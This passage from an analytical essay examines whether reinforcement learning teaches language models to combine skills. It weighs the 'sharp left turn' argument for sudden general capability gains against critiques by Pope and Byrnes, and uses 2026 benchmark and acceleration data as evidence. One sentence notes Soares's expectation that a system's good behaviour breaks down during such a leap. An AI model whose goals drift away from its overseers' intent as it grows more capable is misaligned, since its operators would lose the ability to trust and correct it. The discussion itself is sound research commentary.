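The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved 17 per cent of problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single text functions raised this to about 20 per cent, and also training on pairs of functions raised it to 35 per cent. A model without the Countdown basics failed completely. Text functions and arithmetic have little in common on the surface, so this is some of the best behavioural evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen something that several tasks use.

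However, Yuan and colleagues first trained the model only on single functions, which may have taught it to stop after one step. Before reinforcement learning, the model ignored the combination entirely in more than half of its answers to three-function problems. Reinforcement learning may therefore have partly undone a side effect of the earlier training. It could also have taught the model a habit of working through every step, which would help in Countdown even if the two tasks shared no other mechanism.

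Other experiments also found that practising skills separately is not enough for a model to learn to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills through reinforcement learning mostly failed on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills does not reliably improve performance on combined tasks.

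Findings are more mixed on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped with algebra problems of three to five parts only if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part examples. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues started reinforcement learning with pairs, where the model sometimes succeeded by chance. Starting with three to five parts may have produced too few successes to learn from.

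*Composition-RL* (2026) extends the idea to ordinary mathematics by joining two problems so that solving one requires the answer to the other. Training on these joined problems instead of separate ones raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40 to 69 per cent in a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58 to 78 per cent in one with 30 billion. The gains at four model sizes were 29, 27, 10 and 20 points, so they did not rise or fall steadily with scale.

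Some of these gains could come from models carrying out each step more reliably, without learning any new skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that errors compound over a chain of steps. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 60 per cent of the time, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of solving the whole problem in 256 attempts. At 90 per cent per step, it has a 12 per cent chance of succeeding on the first attempt. A problem that seemed impossible can therefore become solvable without any change in the model's method.

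Even when models learn to combine steps, the skill may not be fully general. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that training on Countdown helped the model solve problems with more numbers and new forms of arithmetic expression. But the model remained weak on expressions with the complicated part on the right, such as 9 − (8 ÷ (5 − 1)), even compared with others of the same depth. The model writes from left to right, so it has to plan the right-hand part before writing it.

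### Memory, answer format and length

If the pretraining data included a test problem or something very similar, the base model may occasionally recall the answer. Reinforcement learning could make that recall more frequent, which would look like better reasoning. Yuan and colleagues suggest that overlap between training and test data may also explain why base models do so well on standard benchmarks when given many attempts, which leaves little room for reinforcement learning to improve them. Tests that use invented functions and programming languages avoid this problem, but they are less like the tasks people want models to do.

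Some of the transfer that Huan and colleagues found probably came from the model learning the answer format. Their base model scored only about 10 per cent on planning and conversation, perhaps because it often put its answers in the wrong form. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reduced this problem by training models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, without practising the answer formats of the tests used afterwards. Scores rose on four standard mathematics benchmarks, and the gains came from reinforcement learning, not the imitation stage before it. This is good evidence of transfer, though only within mathematics. Format matters less when a model gets many attempts at a question, because only one answer has to be correct and in the right form.

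Answer length is harder to rule out as a cause. Reasoning training often makes models write longer solutions, and extra written steps can help in many subjects. In NVIDIA's long training run, scores and length at first rose together, but in the next stage scores kept rising while length stayed about the same, so length was not the only cause. Length also affects how many attempts each model should get in a fair comparison. If a trained model's solutions are eight times as long as the base model's, one of its attempts uses as much text as eight of the base model's. A base model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has a 15 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

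## What the evidence predicts about sudden general problem-solving

Training a language model on one subject has so far improved its performance on others only modestly. Some writers on AI still expect models to suddenly get much better in many fields at once, and their argument depends on something like consolidation.

### The argument for a jump

Soares set out the best-known version in 2022. As a series of numbered steps, it runs roughly like this:

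1. Many kinds of training reward the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully.
2. Those lessons have a simple common structure, so one compact method can capture them.
3. With enough training, a system finds this method, which displaces the special tricks it used before.
4. The method works in fields far from anything in the training data.
5. Ability therefore rises in many fields at once, and quickly.

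Step 3 is the claim about consolidation. Soares describes good thinking as a well that a system slides into if training pushes it far enough. He doesn't say what then happens to the system's earlier problem-solving tricks, so the idea that they are displaced is an interpretation of his argument. He also expects the system's good behaviour to break down during the leap, but that is a separate claim about its goals.

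Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, gives a reason for the first two steps in a passage that Byrnes (2025) quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He argues that a faulty way of forming beliefs produces wrong predictions in every field, so training on any subject pushes against it.

The main evidence for the last two steps is human history. Evolution never selected people for rocket engineering, yet people reached the Moon. Soares points out that the highest speed, altitude and cargo weight managed by any animal began rising much faster when humans started using machines. He doesn't assume that the AI redesigns itself, since humans outdid other animals without redesigning their brains.

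Even if the first four steps are right, the fifth doesn't follow. A general method could take over one field at a time, or improve gradually without a noticeable leap. A jump also requires that a single weakness was limiting many abilities. For example, a system might have learned chemistry, law and programming but be unable to follow any plan longer than an hour. Fixing that weakness would make all three kinds of knowledge much more useful at once.

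### Culture, continuity and open-ended learning

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human abilities leapt because people became able to pass on knowledge, and that AI training has no equivalent cause. Without this ability, what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. If people passed on even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, that learning would accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change.

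AI developers already put most of their computing power into one long training run and keep the result, so they can't make a comparable gain by preserving learning that used to be lost. Pope holds that bigger or better brains made individuals more capable only gradually. In his view, human ability became so broad because science kept widening what people could learn from. He therefore sees no reason to expect a sudden gain in generality without a similar widening of the training data.

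*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because any two events differ somewhere in their causes. The point about method is fair, but it doesn't make evolution strong evidence. Humans are one case, and Pope explains that case without a general mechanism that suddenly replaces narrower ones.

Byrnes has a better reply. He thinks open-ended progress needs three things: generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month will come out knowing more mathematics, even with no new data. Byrnes argues that Pope's account of culture covers how people generate and pass on ideas but omits the other two. An AI with all three could go far beyond its training data.

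When Byrnes wrote, he thought that public models lacked the full set, partly because their judgments did not change what they permanently knew. Models have improved a great deal since. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Solving them must have required both generating and selecting ideas, but it does not show whether the model retains what it discovers. Byrnes's route to a jump also doesn't require consolidation. If a large collection of heuristics judged ideas well enough, a system could build on its own results without any single general mechanism.

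Another objection comes from people who expect continuous progress. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at something valuable, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse at it. Evolution did not select for producing technology, so an ability useful for technology could go unexploited for a long time, whereas AI developers look for useful abilities and train for them directly.

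This argument is persuasive if a half-finished general method is already somewhat useful, but such a method may not be. In the small network that grokked modular addition, the general method developed over thousands of passes through the data while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. However, a language model has many tasks, and a half-finished method that is useless on one may already help with another.

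### Four patterns of transfer

The possible outcomes predict different patterns when researchers train models of several sizes on one subject and test them on another. Take programming and law. Dividing the gain in law by the gain in programming gives a rough measure of transfer. These invented figures show what one might expect:

| What happens as models grow | Smallest model | Second | Third | Largest |
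|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics accumulate | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Shared parts stay the same | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Heuristics merge gradually | 5% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Heuristics merge late | 5% | 5% | 5% | 60% |

If heuristics accumulate, practice in programming adds rules for programming, and performance in law improves mainly when the training data contains more law. If models of every size use the same parts across subjects, improving a part helps every subject that uses it, so gains are broad but not sudden. If heuristics merge gradually, practice in one subject becomes steadily more useful for others. If they merge late, the results look the same as under accumulation until the merger happens.

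That last point makes a late merger hard to test in advance. Soares admits that most of the early evidence he expects is already available, so people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He says that either a technical understanding of intelligence or seeing systems pass some high thresholds of ability without a sharp turn could change his mind.

Transfer scores would also need supporting evidence from inside the models, because a habit such as checking one's work could produce any of the rows with rising scores. If a late merger caused the gains, disabling the general mechanism should hurt performance in both programming and law in the largest model, and the smaller models should have no such mechanism to disable. If the parts had been shared all along, disabling them should damage models of every size in much the same way. Tigges and colleagues found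 circuits that were stable across model sizes, which resembles this last case, though only for one easy task.

### Three kinds of abruptness

"Sudden" can describe a change inside the network, a rise in a benchmark score, or an effect on the world, and any of these can happen without the others.

Induction heads form quickly but cause only a modest bump in the loss curve. In models trained on modular addition, the internal mechanism changed slowly, but test performance jumped.

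Real-world effects depend on thresholds too. Suppose a job takes a researcher three hours, and checking an AI agent's attempt takes one. If the attempt fails, the researcher does the job by hand. With a success rate of s, delegating the job takes on average

1 + 3 × (1 − s) hours.

At a success rate of 23 per cent this is 3.3 hours, so delegating wastes time, but at 46 per cent it is 2.6 hours, so delegating saves time. The hour for checking is made up, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports both success rates for the company's own agents, in March and October, on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that agents' working time per researcher rose 11-fold between May and October. Several things could explain that rise, including better tools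 for running agents side by side, but a threshold like this would be enough to make use grow much faster than ability.

Revenue growth can accelerate for an even simpler reason. Faster-growing companies make up an increasing share of total revenue, so the total can accelerate even if no company's own growth does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025, and an annualized 8 in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If a company with revenue of 10 grows 3.5-fold every year and a company with revenue of 1 grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

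### A 50-step task and the emergence debate

Benchmark scores can jump just because errors compound over the steps of a task. If the model gets each of n steps right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, then

success = pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% |

On a 50-step task, raising per-step accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent raises the success rate from about 0.5 to 61 per cent. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and never corrected. If a model at 90 per cent learned to catch and fix half its mistakes, its per-step accuracy would rise to 95 per cent and its success rate on the same task would rise about fifteenfold. Correcting mistakes would help with long tasks in any subject, so ability could rise in many fields at once without the mechanisms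 for those fields merging.

This calculation is central to a debate about emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. The paper collects many examples in which performance stayed near chance over a range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric produces most of these jumps. Exact matching, for example, gives no credit for a five-digit answer with four correct digits. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many tokens differed from the right answer, improvement with size became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics,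 both all-or-nothing. The researchers also made ordinary image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough metric.

A sudden jump in a score is poor evidence of a sudden change inside the model, and a smooth curve is no evidence that the mechanism stayed the same. A model's accuracy on each step of an addition could rise from 90 to 99 per cent because training tuned hundreds of separate rules, or because one carrying procedure gradually replaced them. A metric that requires every step to be correct is often the one that matters in practice, since a program with one fatal error doesn't run.

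Later work suggests that some thresholds are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes by how well they predicted their pretraining text. On several tests, performance stayed at chance until the prediction loss fell below a certain value, and smoother metrics showed the same threshold. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found another source of apparent jumps by training many copies of the same small network from different random starting points. Some copies learned a solution that worked on longer inputs and others didn't, and the proportion that succeeded changed gradually with size. A graph with only one copy per size could therefore show a jump purely by luck.

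### Sudden skills in a smooth total

Smooth overall progress could also consist of many sudden changes. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a network learns separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. It learns them in order of how often they are useful. If the k-th skill is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then after n skills the avoidable loss that remains is proportional to

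1/(n+1)^(α+1) + 1/(n+2)^(α+1) + … ≈ 1/(α × n^α).

With α = 1, a network with 10 skills still has about 6 per cent of the original avoidable loss, and one with 100 skills has 0.6 per cent. The 101st skill removes only about 0.006 per cent of the original avoidable loss, so even if the network learned it suddenly, the drop would be too small to notice in the overall loss.

Michaud and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a small network trained on many separate puzzles, some more common than others. The network learned each puzzle abruptly, while its average loss fell smoothly. In the Pythia language models, they grouped tokens that seemed to depend on the same skill, such as continuing a numbered list. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at a particular model size, but on others it fell gradually, perhaps because those tokens depend on several skills.

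If models learn skills in order of usefulness, their heuristics are less likely to merge into a general method late in training, because a method that helps with nearly every task is useful most often and should come first. Induction heads fit this well, since they are very general and appear in the first few per cent of training. The version of the idea that Huang and colleagues tested predicts the same thing.

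A general method might still be learned late because it needs more capacity or builds on many earlier skills. Column addition, for instance, is of little use to someone who doesn't know the single-digit sums. The basic quantization model leaves out such capacity requirements and dependencies, so it gives a reason to doubt a late merger but can't rule one out.

### The record of 2026

This year's closest thing to a sudden leap in general problem-solving came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. When the test came out in March, humans could solve all of it and leading models scored under 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

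That run used software adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3 per cent. A cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 98.2 per cent with the adapted software and 54.9 per cent without it. The adapted software thus added 30 to 43 points without any change to the models themselves. Even 70 per cent is a very large improvement in eight months on puzzles that models can't solve by recalling facts. But solving them takes many decisions in a row, so a moderate improvement in each decision could account for much of the rise.

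Robot control also improved sharply. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent in a simulated test with a two-arm robot, up from 27.6 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the improvement extends to robot tasks on which it never explicitly trained the model. This kind of gain fits Soares's prediction. It would count against Pope if it came without wider training data, but that isn't clear, because practice at interpreting images or writing control code could help with a robot task that the model has never seen.

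Performance is less even on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. But on Epoch's own work, Astra averaged 65 per cent of the employee standard and Fable averaged 17 points more. Models with similar overall scores can evidently have quite different abilities. Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, but lost to it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

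According to OpenAI's figures, its agents have improved rapidly at research tasks but succeed far more often at some kinds than at others. Between March and October, their success rate doubled on tasks of two to four hours and rose from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for serving models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates for broader categories of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building infrastructure.

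These numbers don't fit the simplest version of the step calculation. If a task twice as long were just two shorter tasks in a row, a success rate of 23 per cent would fall to 5 per cent (0.23²), and 46 per cent would fall to 21 per cent. The agents instead succeeded at 13 and 35 per cent of the longer tasks. They may recover from many of their mistakes. Or the tasks may differ so much in kind that length is not the main difficulty, and agents nearly always succeed at some and nearly always fail at others. The gap between monitoring a run and writing serving code makes this second explanation plausible. Researchers may also hand over only the long tasks they expect to go well. OpenAI warns, as Infobae notes, that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks people delegate.

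In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the same data to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. By his estimate, agents at OpenAI reach 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and those at Google on tasks of about 9 minutes. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length, since an expert may finish in a tenth of the time a generally skilled programmer needs. The rest suggests that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with answers a program can check. Those tasks are also the easiest to use in reinforcement learning, so training may explain some of the unevenness in the agents' performance.

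### Broad gains, uneven abilities

The gains of 2026 span mathematics, puzzles, robotics, software and research work, but the resulting abilities are uneven, sometimes strikingly. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that reach expert level on hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple.

One such failure looks very much like a heuristic. In February 2026, people began asking models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. In one test, 42 of 53 models said to walk, although the car must be there to be washed. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* (2026) also describes an analysis of six open models, in which the short distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as strongly as the goal of washing the car. A rule about walking short distances had outweighed the reasoning the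 question required. Those models are now well behind the best ones, so the example shows only that such rules can persist in otherwise capable systems.

A model can have a general mechanism and still perform unevenly across tasks. It might have one good procedure for solving problems but lack the facts or tools for certain tasks, or stop too early. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shared neurons often computed the correct sum on questions about months that the model then got wrong. Broad improvement doesn't establish a general mechanism either, because more data, computing power and training environments could improve many separate sets of rules at once. An index that combines many benchmarks would rise whether the model had improved a general mechanism or those separate rules.

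OpenAI's figures by task type don't show how broad the recent gains are, because they give each type's recent success rate but not how much it has improved. If coding for serving models had risen from 2 to 25 per cent while monitoring rose from 75 to 79, the weaker skill would be catching up. If coding had stayed at 25 per cent throughout, the gains would be much narrower than the averages suggest.

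### Speed as evidence of mechanism

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress has also accelerated since 2023 on three of four measures, and that a separate trend line for reasoning models fits those three best. Reasoning models' benchmark scores started with a one-off jump and have since risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. But Venhoff and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly taught models when to use reasoning steps they could already perform, at least in models of up to 32 billion parameters. A new training method can therefore accelerate progress on benchmarks without merging any mechanisms.

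In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have been rising 1.9 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a factor of 1.4 when models from all developers are included, so some of the change may be particular to Anthropic. METR's estimate is difficult to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

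METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Neither explanation addresses what has changed inside the models. METR heard that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting people. Such assistance can speed up the search for narrow improvements as easily as the search for general ones.

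In 2023, Pope named two ways that very fast progress could still happen, AIs doing AI research and AIs gathering their own training data. He expected the first to make progress accelerate sharply around the time that AIs contribute more to the research than people do. Such rapid progress is compatible with his view, and it isn't what Soares meant by a sharp left turn.

Two companies' models could both double their scores in every field within a year for different reasons. At one company, a thousand agents might have written separate training exercises for a thousand skills. At the other, the model might have developed a single procedure that it applies to all of those skills. The benchmark results would look the same until someone tested the models on a problem unlike any of the thousand exercises.
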